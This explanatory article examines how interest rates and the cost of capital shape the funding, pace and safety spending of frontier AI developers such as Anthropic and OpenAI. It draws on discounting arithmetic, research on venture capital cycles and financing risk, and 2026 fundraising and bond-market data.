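# How the cost of capital shapes the pace and safety of frontier AI

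## What the cost of capital is and who pays for frontier AI

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors and lenders require before they will fund a company or project. It matters when a business has to spend money well before it earns any. Frontier AI, meaning the training of models at or near the highest level of capability, is an extreme case. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google pays for chips, data centers and researchers well before it knows what the resulting models will earn. Some of these companies spend far more than their customers pay them and rely on outside funding to cover the difference. The cost of capital may affect how fast they build and how long they can afford to pause to check what they have built.

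### A safe rate plus a premium

The return investors require has two parts. The first is the risk-free rate, the return on the safest loans, usually approximated by the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasury notes). *How are benchmark borrowing costs measured?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that the US government has not defaulted on these debts, so their yield is a baseline for valuing anything riskier. The second part is the risk premium, the extra return investors want for the chance of losing money.

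The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets the rate for overnight loans between banks, but bond trading determines the ten-year yield. That yield moves with what traders expect of growth, inflation and the Fed's future decisions. It also includes a term premium, which Chavez-Dreyfuss and Matthews (2026), in *Fed highlights economic strength but muddies outlook for Treasuries*, describe as extra pay for holding a long bond. The premium can rise even when expectations about the Fed haven't changed. A data center takes years to pay for itself, so its owner has more reason to watch the ten-year yield than the overnight rate.

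For debt, the risk premium is easy to see. If a company's ten-year bonds yield 6.5% while the government's yield 5%, the company pays a credit spread of 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Shares promise no fixed payment, so their premium has to be estimated, and estimates differ by several points. The textbook method is the capital asset pricing model:

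cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market premium

The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly one company's shares move with the whole market (the average is 1). With a risk-free rate of 5%, a market premium of 5 points and a β of 1.4, shareholders want a 12% return. A company that raises a quarter of its money from the bonds above and the rest from these shareholders has an average cost of capital of about 10.6%, or a little less after tax, because interest payments reduce its tax bill. Borrowing more lowers the average by less than this calculation suggests, because shareholders are paid after lenders and want a higher return as the company's debt grows.

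### What a rate does to a distant payoff

A sum X that arrives t years from now is worth, today,

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

where PV is the present value and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate that converts future money into its value today. Investors use their cost of capital for r. The logic is that of a savings account run backwards: $61 billion left to grow at 5% becomes $100 billion in ten years, so nobody who can earn 5% elsewhere should pay more than $61 billion now for a promise of $100 billion then. At 12%, roughly what shareholders want in the example above, the same promise is worth $32 billion. At 25%, a rate nearer to what venture capitalists (investors who buy shares in young private companies) look for, it is worth $11 billion.

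| $100 billion due in | Worth today at 5% | At 12% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $95 billion | $89 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 years | $78 billion | $57 billion | $33 billion |
| 10 years | $61 billion | $32 billion | $11 billion |
| 20 years | $38 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

A change in r matters more for payoffs that are further away, because the rate compounds. If r rises from 12% to 13%, a payoff one year away loses 0.9% of its present value, one ten years away loses 8.5%, and one twenty years away loses 16%. For small changes, the proportional loss on a payoff t years away is about t / (1 + r) times the rise in r. This loss can reverse an investment decision. Suppose a project costs $30 billion now and pays $100 billion in ten years. The payoff is worth $32.2 billion today at 12%, so the project is worth funding, but only $29.5 billion at 13%, so it is not. A project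 that costs the same and pays $34 billion next year is worth funding at either rate.

Uncertain ventures are sensitive to interest rates mainly because they earn so little in the near term that almost all their value comes from distant payoffs, in the lower rows of the table. For a given wait, a higher discount rate makes a payoff slightly less sensitive to a further increase. One more percentage point cuts the value of a payoff ten years away by 7.7% if investors already discount it at 25%, compared with 8.5% at 12%. The risk premium can also rise with interest rates, since investors may be less willing to take risks when safe bonds pay well.

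Part of that 25% is an allowance for the risk of failure rather than compensation for waiting. A venture with a one-in-three chance of paying $100 billion in ten years, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of $33 billion, which is worth $10.7 billion today at a 12% discount rate. The full $100 billion discounted at 25% is also worth $10.7 billion. An investor who looks only at the success case and demands 25% is therefore making much the same allowance for failure as one who accounts for the odds and demands 12%. Good news about a technology can therefore outweigh a change in interest rates. If the chance of success rises from one in three to two in three, the venture keeps its value even if the discount rate rises from 12% to 20%.

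### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, can pay for AI with earnings from their other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta draw on advertising, while Microsoft and Amazon draw on software, cloud services and, in Amazon's case, retail. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. While it stays positive, a company can build without outsiders' consent. The money still has a cost, because the company could have paid it out as dividends or put it into government bonds at 5%. But the company never has to make a payment to cover that cost, so managers can ignore it for a long time.

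Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent. Both have funded themselves mainly by selling new shares to private investors. Some are venture capital firms and other funds seeking a financial return, and others are strategic investors, companies that also want a customer or a supplier, such as Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI's case. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Its annualized revenue was then $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, though Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its sales look larger than those of rivals that report net figures. The valuation is about 20 times that revenue. By the present-value formula, investors who bought at that valuation would earn 12% a year over ten years if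 the company were worth about $3 trillion at the end, and 25% a year if it were worth about $9 trillion, leaving aside dividends and the sale of further shares.

Strategic investors often fund companies that agree to buy from them. *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital, describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion more in equity, with $5 billion paid at once and the rest tied to milestones. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The page is weaker evidence than a company filing. A strategic investor can accept a lower return on its shares if it makes up the difference on sales, so outsiders can't easily work out the true cost of this capital.

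Bonds suit companies that can repay lenders from other income. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have all sold them as their building plans outgrew their cash. A young lab with large losses has much less to offer a lender, so it tends to borrow indirectly, through leases and similar contracts. Someone else builds the data center, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one deal, which borrows the money and owns the asset), and the developer pays to use it. Hyperscalers do this too. In 2025, Meta arranged its Hyperion site in Louisiana this way, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl owning most of the venture. A developer's payments have to cover the owner's cost of capital, and the owner's loan terms depend partly on how reliable the developer looks. So higher interest rates can raise a developer's costs even if it has never issued a bond.

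Developers can also raise money by selling shares to the public. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before a public share sale, and said the sale would depend on market conditions. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the developer xAI, had filed its own S-1 in May. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January, while DeepSeek, also Chinese, was funded by the profits of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. A listing gives a developer access to a much larger pool of money, but it also means that outside investors reprice the company every trading day.

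### What counts as safety posture

A developer's safety posture is what it spends on safety, how long it tests, and whether it will delay or pause when risks appear. Each of these costs money in a different way.

Safety research covers work on making models do what their developers intend, understanding their inner workings, and measuring dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. It uses salaries and computing capacity that could have gone into a stronger model. Testing time is the period between the end of training and release when staff or outsiders look for faults. Its direct cost is modest, but the model earns nothing from customers until release. Security means protecting the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it) from theft, and keeping the model itself inside the systems where it belongs. It costs money and slows researchers down. Willingness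 to delay is a developer's readiness to hold back a release or stop training because of bad test results. It is the hardest of the four to observe, since a developer shows it only when something has gone wrong.

Discounting gives a rough estimate of what a delay costs. If a pause pushes all of a company's future profits back by three months and changes nothing else, the company loses 1.2% of its value at a discount rate of 5%, 2.8% at 12% and 5.4% at 25%. For a company worth $965 billion, the loss at 12% is $27 billion. The actual loss could be higher, because rivals may win customers during the pause and the company must keep paying rent on data centers. It could be much lower if the pause prevents an accident or keeps a customer's trust. Discounting also shrinks the benefits of caution. Averting a disaster ten years from now is worth about a third of the disaster's cost at 12%, and about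 a tenth at 25%.

### Interest rates from 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed cut its overnight rate to between 0 and 0.25% and left it there for two years. It then raised the rate eleven times from March 2022 to July 2023, to 5.25–5.50%, and cut it six times, to 3.50–3.75% by December 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*. Long-term rates rose too, but they did not fall when the Fed cut. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* shows the ten-year yield averaging 0.89% in 2020, 1.45% in 2021, 2.95% in 2022, 3.96% in 2023, 4.21% in 2024 and 4.29% in 2025. It began 2026 at 4.19%. On September 16, 2026 the Fed raised its range to 3.75–4%, its first rise since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Bonds were already selling off by then. The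 ten-year yield rose more in the quarter to September than in any other quarter this century, according to Reuters' *Yields fall after US 10-year hits highest since 2002* (2026), which lists the AI and data-center boom among the causes, alongside energy costs. The yield touched 5.34% on October 1 and 5.36% on October 7, a level last seen in early 2002, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Pays Highest Borrowing Costs Since 2000* (2026). It then eased, moving between 4.84% and 5.15% during November, according to Tiarsmith's *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (2026). On December 1 it stood at 4.98%, and traders fully expected the Fed to raise rates by another quarter point on December 9, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

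### From interest rates to safety

On arithmetic alone, this rise in yields should have made long-term investments less attractive. With a constant risk premium of 7 percentage points, $100 billion due in ten years was worth $47 billion at the average yield of 2020 and $31 billion at the yield of October 1, 2026, a third less.

The argument that interest rates affect AI safety is a chain of claims. When rates rise, investors and lenders demand higher returns, so developers raise less money or accept worse terms. With less money, they buy less computing capacity and build more slowly. But they also need to meet the debts and contracts they have signed, so they are under pressure to sell sooner, which leaves less time for testing and makes them less willing to pause. Higher rates could therefore make AI development both slower and less careful, in which case the net effect on safety depends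 on the size of each effect as well as its direction.

A change in the cost of capital may not affect the pace or safety of frontier AI. When interest rates rise, investors may accept a smaller premium for risk because they think AI is more likely to succeed. Something similar happened in the dot-com boom, which went ahead even though the ten-year Treasury yield averaged between 5.3% and 6.4% in every year from 1996 to 2000, according to FRED. A hyperscaler with enough cash can keep building even if borrowing becomes expensive. Chips or electricity may run short before money does, in which case cheaper capital only raises their prices. Contracts can also commit companies to less spending than their headline totals suggest. InterCapital reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in a deal that runs to May 2029, but that either side can leave on 90 days'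 notice. And managers can protect or neglect a safety team whether or not the company is doing well financially.

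## How interest rates change venture investment and risk-taking

Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money. A firm's managers, called general partners, raise a fund from pension funds, university endowments and insurers, called limited partners. The firm buys shares in startups over the next few years and pays the limited partners back, with any gains, when the startups go public or another company buys them. Interest rates affect this cycle at several points, and some of the effects take years to appear.

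### How a rate change reaches a startup

Low bond yields push cautious institutions toward startups. A pension fund, for example, has promised fixed payments to retirees, so it plans around a target return. Suppose the target is 7% and the fund keeps 60% of its money in safe bonds. When bonds yield 5%, the other 40% has to earn 10%. When bonds yield 1%, it has to earn 16%, and few assets besides venture funds and other risky private investments offer any hope of that.

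Rising rates can also stop a pension fund from making new venture investments even if its view of startups hasn't changed. Take a $100 billion fund that aims to keep 10% of its money in venture funds. A jump in rates cuts the value of its listed shares and bonds by 20%, but its venture holdings, which aren't traded daily, stay on its books at $10 billion. They now make up 12% of an $82 billion portfolio, so the fund stops committing new money to venture until their share returns to 10%.

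Lower rates raise the value of distant profits, so a startup can sell a smaller share of itself for the same cash. They also tend to lift the stock market, which makes it easier for startups to go public. Venture funds rely heavily on these public offerings. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, cite estimates that about half of venture-backed startups end up worth nothing to their investors and that a tenth of investments bring in 85% of the returns. If the few winners can't go public, limited partners don't get their money back and have less to put into the next fund. Lower rates also increase overall spending, though this matters less to a startup that is years away from having a product.

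Venture funds take one to three years to invest the money they raise, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. A firm that raised money when rates were low can therefore keep investing it for some time after rates rise.

### Measuring the effect of a rate rise

The Federal Reserve usually raises rates when the economy is strong, and a strong economy is good for startups, so comparing years of high and low rates would mix the effect of rates with the effect of growth. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, avoid this problem by using monetary policy shocks, the part of each rate change that economic conditions don't explain. Their main series builds on work by Christina and David Romer, who compared the Fed's intended rate changes with its staff's forecasts for the economy. If the forecasts would normally lead to a rise of a quarter point and the Fed raised rates by half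 a point, the extra quarter point is the shock.

The shocks run from 1969 to 2007. For each horizon of h quarters, Ma and Zimmermann estimate

x(t+h) = α + β(h) × shock(t) + γ × controls(t) + error

where x is the logarithm of, say, venture investment, and β(h) is the effect of the shock h quarters later. The controls include the past year's values of the outcome itself, interest rates, output, prices, unemployment and credit conditions. Plotting β(h) for each quarter gives the path of the response. Ma and Zimmermann scale the results to a tightening of one percentage point, and they find roughly the same effects in reverse for a cut.

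| Measure | Largest fall | When |
|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide investment in R&D and other intellectual property | about 1% | within 2 years |
| R&D spending at listed companies | about 3% | after 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital investment | up to 25% | within 1 to 3 years |
| Patents in important technologies | up to 9% | after 2 to 4 years |
| Index of the economic value of new patents | up to 9% | after 2 to 3 years |

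The important technologies are about 300 that emerged after 1976, such as cloud computing and electric vehicles, and that executives later mentioned often in calls with investors. Patents in other technologies fell by only about half as much, and the total number of patents showed no clear response. So tight monetary policy does not seem to reduce only speculative or low-value innovation. But the list favors ideas that many companies went on to use, and Ma and Zimmermann suggest that these patents may partly reflect how fast companies adopt new technologies rather than how fast anyone invents them. In NBER's research summary *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending* (2023), the patent-value index is down by nearly 10% after two years and almost back to its starting level after six. Ma and Zimmermann did not measure the effect on the economy's output directly, but they infer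 from other research that such a dip would leave it about 1% lower five years later.

The 25% figure for venture capital is the most striking in the table and also the least certain. Ma and Zimmermann warn that noisy historical data make the venture estimate imprecise. The figure is also the lowest point on a jagged path, and picking the lowest point tends to exaggerate a fall. The venture data start only in 1980, when the industry was small, and the shocks end before the long period of near-zero rates. Other errors could make the estimates too small. If the shocks still contain some of the Fed's response to a booming economy, the true effects are larger, and a version of the shocks designed to remove that response does give slightly larger effects. Official figures may also make R&D look steadier than it is, because statisticians fill in the quarters between annual surveys. It seems safe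 to conclude that venture investment reacts much more strongly than R&D, but not that it falls by a quarter for each percentage point that rates rise.

Discounting alone can't explain a fall of that size. Ma and Zimmermann estimate that the temporary rate rises in the study change the direct cost of investing for only about a year, which lowers the value of a distant payoff by less than 1%. Most of the effect must come through other routes. After a shock, the Nasdaq share index is about 8% lower for three to four years, and the premium that investors demand for holding corporate bonds rises slightly. Large listed companies, which have plenty of cash, also patent less, which suggests weaker demand from customers. Early-stage startups, which often have nothing to sell yet, raise less money, which suggests that investors are reluctant to take risks.

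If interest rates work mainly by changing investors' appetite for risk, they may not affect a sector that excites investors for other reasons. Ma and Zimmermann note that electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computing through the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. They think monetary policy affects the ordinary pace of innovation, but that nobody yet knows whether it affects technological revolutions, because these are too rare for a statistical test.

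A more recent doctoral thesis, *Essays on Finance, Macrofinance, and Machine Learning applied in Finance* (Marinho, 2025), uses a different kind of shock, surprises in Fed announcements, and follows venture deals in 30,805 companies from 1990 to 2023. It measures each surprise by how far the price of bets on the Fed's rate moves in the 30 minutes around the announcement, after removing the part that earlier economic data could have predicted. A surprise rise of a quarter point reduces the number of deals by 2.33%, which scales to roughly 9% for a full point. That is well short of 25%, but deals also get smaller, so the money invested falls by more than the number of deals. Startups wait longer between funding rounds, more young ones fail, and venture firms launch fewer new funds.

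Ma and Zimmermann find that investment in both early- and late-stage startups falls when interest rates rise. Marinho finds instead that investors cut back on the youngest companies and put more money into mature ones, whose profits are closer and so lose less value. Frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit neatly into either group because they have large revenues, like mature companies, but their valuations depend on profits many years away, like those of young companies.

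### Why higher rates can also raise demand for venture capital

Evidence from outside the United States also links low rates to more venture money. Bellavitis, Fisch and Vismara (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Venture Capital Markets*, studied 31 countries from 2004 to 2019 and found that venture firms raise more when interest rates turn negative, meaning that savers pay to keep their money in safe assets. They suggest three reasons. Managers of other people's money may face legal trouble for holding assets that are sure to lose value. Limited partners look for substitutes when their usual investments pay nothing. And people tend to dislike a sure loss more than an equally large cut in a gain. The legal reason and the dislike of sure losses are strongest below zero, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a fall from 5% to 4%.

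In work with Natalia Matanova, Bellavitis also found an effect in the opposite direction, with high interest rates raising entrepreneurs' demand for venture money. Borrowing from a bank lets a founder keep all the shares, but selling some of them to a venture fund looks more attractive when the loan rate is 10% than when it is 5%.

Both results can be true because they describe different sides of one market. The price of venture money is the share of the company that a founder gives up for a given sum. When rates rise, investors offer less money at any given price, and founders who might have borrowed want more of it. Both changes raise the price, but the first reduces the amount invested and the second increases it, so the total can rise or fall. The extra demand matters most where banks are willing to lend to founders. It hardly applies to a startup with heavy losses and no collateral,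 which could never get a cheap loan, so higher rates leave that startup with less money on worse terms.

Interest rates tend to be high when the economy is growing and founders have more to invest in. A study that compares rates with venture totals without accounting for growth can find that the two rise together, even if a rate rise on its own would reduce investment.

### The contraction of 2022 and 2023

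US venture investment peaked in 2021, while interest rates were still very low. Axios' *Venture capital investments fell in 2023* (2024) reports that investors put $242.2 billion into 17,592 US startups in 2022 and $170.6 billion into 15,766 in 2023, a fall of 30% in dollars and 10% in the number of companies. Worldwide, venture investment fell by 35% in 2023 to $345.7 billion, the lowest since 2017, though AI startups were an exception, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley startups had their worst funding year since 2019*. According to Ma and Zimmermann, the decline reached every major industry group, not only speculative areas such as crypto, where the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

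The timing of the fall in venture investment fits the Fed's rate rises, which totaled 5.25 points, but its size fits less well. If each point cut venture investment by 25%, the rises would have cut it by 78%. Ma and Zimmermann put the actual fall at about 30% a year, or roughly half over two years. The comparison is rough because most of the rise was a predictable response to inflation rather than a surprise, and part of its effect may have come after 2023.

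The 2023 total was close to the $172.3 billion of 2020, when the Fed's rate was near zero from March onward, and above the ten-year median of $148.2 billion, according to NVCA, the US venture industry's trade association. If low rates alone set the level of investment, the 2020 total should have been much higher than the 2023 total. Much of the fall to the 2023 level seems to have been the end of an unusual boom.

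Investors who could put their money elsewhere left first. Carta's *Investors pulled back from late-stage VC in 2023* reports PitchBook data on deals that included hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and other investors from outside the venture industry. The value of those deals rose by 157% between 2019 and 2021, then fell by 58% by 2023, to about 8% above its 2019 level. Venture firms raised $66.9 billion for new funds in 2023, according to NVCA. Fundraising was much weaker than investment because the industry was still spending money it had raised earlier.

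PitchBook-NVCA (2024), the industry's quarterly report, lists interest rates among the causes of the fall in venture investment but names political risk, above all after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as the biggest change since early 2022. Latin America shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of interest rates. According to Global Entrepreneurship Network's *What's Behind the Ups and Downs of Venture Capital in Latin America?*, venture investment there fell from $16 billion in 2021 to about $4.5 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, while US rates remained above 4%. This fits the idea that global investors retreat to safe dollar assets when those pay well, but the comparison rests on nine yearly figures, and the end of a worldwide boom would produce the same pattern. Updated figures from Ma and Zimmermann show that venture investment recovered in early 2025, though mostly in the United States,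 in information technology and in late-stage deals.

### Financing risk

Investors usually fund a startup in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to fund the next. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, define financing risk as the danger that the next investors won't fund a company even though its prospects, if funded, are as good as before. An investor who expects others to stay away next year has a good reason to stay away now, so the fear can be self-fulfilling even if every investor acts sensibly.

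One of their examples is a startup that needs $1 for a try with a 50% chance of paying $4. If the first try fails, another $1 buys a second try at the same odds. The startup is worth $1.50 more than it costs: $1.00 from the first try and $0.50 from the possibility of a second. Investors would fund the first try even if they knew no one would fund a second.

A riskier startup may not get its first funding if investors fear that later funding won't be available. Suppose the first dollar invested has a 20% chance of returning $4, a 20% chance of showing that the idea is worthless, and a 60% chance of being inconclusive, in which case another dollar buys a 50% chance of $4. If the second round is certain, the startup is worth 40 cents more than it costs. If the second round has less than a one-in-three chance of happening, the startup is worth less than it costs, and nobody funds the first attempt,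 even though the technology is the same.

Investors could protect the startup by handing over both dollars at the start, but the founders would probably spend the second dollar even if the first had proved the idea worthless. That waste costs 20 cents on average, half of what the startup was worth. In the paper's own example, the first try never proves the idea worthless, so paying in advance wastes nothing. Financing risk therefore does the most harm to ventures whose early results are most useful to investors deciding whether to continue, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that these are usually the most innovative ones. Amazon's 2026 deal with Anthropic, which ties most of the money to milestones, is a compromise between paying in advance and paying in stages.

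*Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity* (Chen, 2025) tests whether the fear of limited future funding is enough on its own to change what startups do. Chen had a language model label newspaper articles by whether they implied that a company would struggle to raise money, trained smaller models on those labels, and applied them to 4.1 million articles about US startups. This gives an estimated probability, for each startup and quarter, that future funding will be limited. Because weak startups also get bad press, Chen isolates the part of this probability that moves with economy-wide uncertainty, such as swings in oil prices and exchange rates.

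The main results cover startups that had raised money within the past six quarters and so were not yet short of cash. A 10-point rise in the probability of limited funding led to 8% fewer patents and 19.9% slower employment growth. The chance of failing in a given quarter rose by 0.55 points, nearly three times the usual rate. Startups cut original and exploratory work the most. Later-stage and larger startups reacted more strongly than young ones in most respects, which suggests that size gives a company little protection if it still depends on investors.

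These estimated effects may be too large. *Financing Risk and Startup Growth*, a conference poster by Chen, also reports plain correlations, and for patents the effect estimated from uncertainty shocks is about 20 times as large. Noise in the news-based measure could explain some of the gap, because noise shrinks plain correlations. But uncertainty can also hurt startups directly, for instance by making customers put off purchases, and Chen's method would attribute that harm to financing risk. The shocks are also to uncertainty, not interest rates, so the results apply to a rate rise only if it frightens investors.

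A startup worried about funding might save its cash or take a big risk to impress the next investor, and theory doesn't settle which it will do. Chen finds that startups, on average, choose caution. An AI developer that took the risk could rush out a stronger model to win its next round of funding.

### What investors fund when money is plentiful

If investors become cautious when they fear that funding will be scarce, they should take more risk when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* by following 12,285 US startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. They called a quarter active if investors funded more new startups than in the typical quarter of its period.

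| | First funded in active quarters | First funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (companies that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (companies that went public) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

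Startups funded in active quarters failed more often, but their successes were larger, even when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year. If investors had simply lowered their standards, the successes should have been smaller. Multiplying the share of startups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per startup funded in active quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. The startups from active quarters also raised more money, so their investors did not necessarily earn better returns.

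Part of the pattern comes from a change in who invests. Inexperienced investors backed more failures in active quarters, without bigger successes to offset them. But individual experienced firms also chose riskier startups when money was plentiful, and those startups had the larger successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times the usual projects still get money and "new, more radical things get money as well."

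More venture money may lead investors to fund riskier startups, or new technologies may be risky and attract money at the same time. To separate these explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often with borrowed money, and have little interest in new inventions. But pension funds and endowments tend to set a single budget for all private investments, so a good year for buyout funds also brings money to venture firms. The extra venture money that arrived this way still went to riskier startups, and the effect was larger than in the simple comparison. However, easy credit helps buyout funds and may also change investors' attitude to risk for years, in which case the method can't fully separate the effect of more money from the effect of that change in attitude.

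Venture markets can be hot even when interest rates are high. The most active quarters in the sample fell in the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, when Treasury yields were high. Those years also account for much of the rise in failures in hot markets. A quarter with 10% more newly funded startups had a failure rate about 1.4 percentage points higher in the full sample, and about 0.6 points higher when those years are excluded.

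### Do investors watch less closely in a boom?

The evidence on oversight is more limited. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that, for a given amount raised, fewer investors shared each first deal in active quarters. Without the adjustment for deal size, the average number of investors was almost the same, 2.20 in active quarters and 2.21 in quiet ones. They suggest that investors in active quarters worried less about later funding and so felt less need for partners. Fewer investors could mean fewer outsiders questioning the founders, but the study did not measure how closely investors supervised.

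*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) documents looser supervision in an approach that venture capitalists call "spray and pray," in which investors give small sums to many startups, take little part in running them, and drop most of them after the first results. The paper traces this approach to a fall in the cost of starting a company, not to booms or low interest rates. When first tests are cheap, an investor can learn more from funding ten of them than from sitting on one board. Cheap capital could encourage the same approach, but the paper's evidence concerns cheap experiments.

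The approach also shifted funding toward startups that could show their prospects quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, whose first tests cost more and reveal less, took a smaller share of innovation. Frontier AI is one of these technologies, so small early-stage funds that spread their money across many startups are poorly suited to funding it.

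## Why AI fundraising grew while interest rates rose

Investors put more money into American AI startups in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, while the ten-year Treasury yield was about three times its 2021 average. Most research suggests that higher interest rates reduce venture investment, so AI looks like a very large exception.

### The record since 2021

The table shows FRED's average ten-year yields alongside the venture totals from the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). The last row uses PitchBook-NVCA's later figures for January to September.

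| Year | Ten-year yield | All US venture investment | AI startups | AI share | Other startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.45% | $358.6 billion | $121.2 billion | 34% | $237.4 billion |
| 2022 | 2.95% | $236.6 billion | $84.1 billion | 36% | $152.5 billion |
| 2023 | 3.96% | $166.2 billion | $70.6 billion | 42% | $95.6 billion |
| 2024 | 4.21% | $215.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 54% | $99.4 billion |
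| 2025 | 4.29% | $319.2 billion | $209.0 billion | 65% | $110.2 billion |
| 2026, to September | 4.2% in January, 5.3% on October 1 | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion | 83% | about $89 billion |

PitchBook revises its old totals, so some differ by a few percent from the figures Axios reported at the time. The AI column also depends on which companies count as AI. AI startups raised 4.2 times as much in 2025 as in 2020 according to the *Venture Monitor*, but 6.5 times as much according to NVCA's yearbook (NVCA 2026).

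The rise in interest rates affected AI investment too. Between 2021 and 2023, as the average ten-year yield rose by 2.5 points, investment in AI startups fell by 42%, compared with 60% for other startups. AI investment then nearly tripled over the next two years, but the average ten-year yield rose by only a third of a point in that period, and the Fed spent part of it cutting its overnight rate.

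The record half-year of 2026 also came before the worst of that year's bond sell-off. In the mid-year *Venture Monitor*, J.P. Morgan still expected the ten-year yield to stay in the mid- to high-4% range through December. After yields jumped, venture investment fell to $98.4 billion in the third quarter, from an average of about $206 billion in the previous two. AI startups received roughly $70 billion of the third-quarter total. Higher yields may have caused the drop, but the quarter also had no round as large as Anthropic's in May, and the biggest fundraisers were turning from private investors to the stock market. So AI fundraising mostly grew while rates were high, rather than while they were rising fast.

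### Anthropic's valuation and cash

Interest rates can explain very little of the change in Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and at $965 billion on May 28 (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure includes $65 billion of new money, so the shares that existed in February rose in value from $380 billion to $900 billion, a factor of 2.4. The ten-year yield rose by about half a point over roughly the same three months. At a discount rate of 12%, an increase of that size cuts the present value of a payoff ten years away by a little over 4%. Investors must have raised their estimate of Anthropic's eventual profits by a factor of about 2.5, or become much less worried about the risk.

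The headline numbers somewhat overstate investors' enthusiasm. PitchBook and NVCA point out that cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, and that a round's published valuation reflects the highest price in the round, though some investors pay less.

Anthropic has spent little of what it raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing, reports that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. At 4%, near the Fed's current rate, $131 billion would earn about $5 billion a year, so a rate rise would at first increase Anthropic's income. The company does not need investors' money soon, although it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. Companies often sell shares when the price is good rather than when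 they are running out of money, so a year's fundraising total partly measures investors' enthusiasm and is a poor guide to what developers spent that year.

### When good news outweighs a higher rate

The simplest explanation for the boom is that expected profits rose faster than the discount rate. Suppose a payoff is ten years away and the discount rate rises from 12% to 13%. The payoff keeps its present value if investors' estimate of it grows by a factor of

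(1.13 / 1.12)^10 ≈ 1.093

or 9.3%. The whole rise in the ten-year yield from its 2021 average to about 5% requires an increase of some 39%, if the risk premium stays at 7 points. A venture with a one-in-three chance of success would need its odds to improve to 46%. News about AI has been much bigger than that. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in the five months to May 2026.

The 9.3% is a minimum because discounting accounts for only a small part of the fall of up to 25% that Ma and Zimmermann estimated, and good news about AI must offset the rest too.

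PitchBook and NVCA favor this explanation, arguing that low rates and plentiful money raised valuations across the board in 2021, whereas expectations of fast AI growth are the main force now. Their 2026 data support the part about AI. At Series A, usually a startup's first large round, the median valuation is $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for others. At Series D and later, the medians are $4.25 billion and $644 million. Cheap money would raise valuations in both groups, so the gap must come from something specific to AI. Higher expected profits would produce it, but so would suppliers investing in their customers or investors panicking about being left out.

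### Investors who also sell to the developers

Profit on sales can add several percentage points to a strategic investor's annual return. Say a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, the developer spends all of it on the cloud company's services, and the cloud company makes a 30% profit on those sales. That $3 billion profit reduces the cost of the shares to $7 billion. To earn 12% a year on $7 billion, the cloud company needs the shares to be worth $21.7 billion after ten years. A financial investor who paid $10 billion for the same shares would earn only 8.1% a year. The supplier's advantage of about 4 points is slightly more than the rise in Treasury yields since 2021. The advantage disappears if the developer would have bought the services anyway.

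Suppliers are prominent investors in the largest deals. Besides the cloud companies' $15 billion, the May round included money from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners. Such shares suit an investor mainly interested in a supply contract, though they may also help a large technology company avoid trouble with competition regulators.

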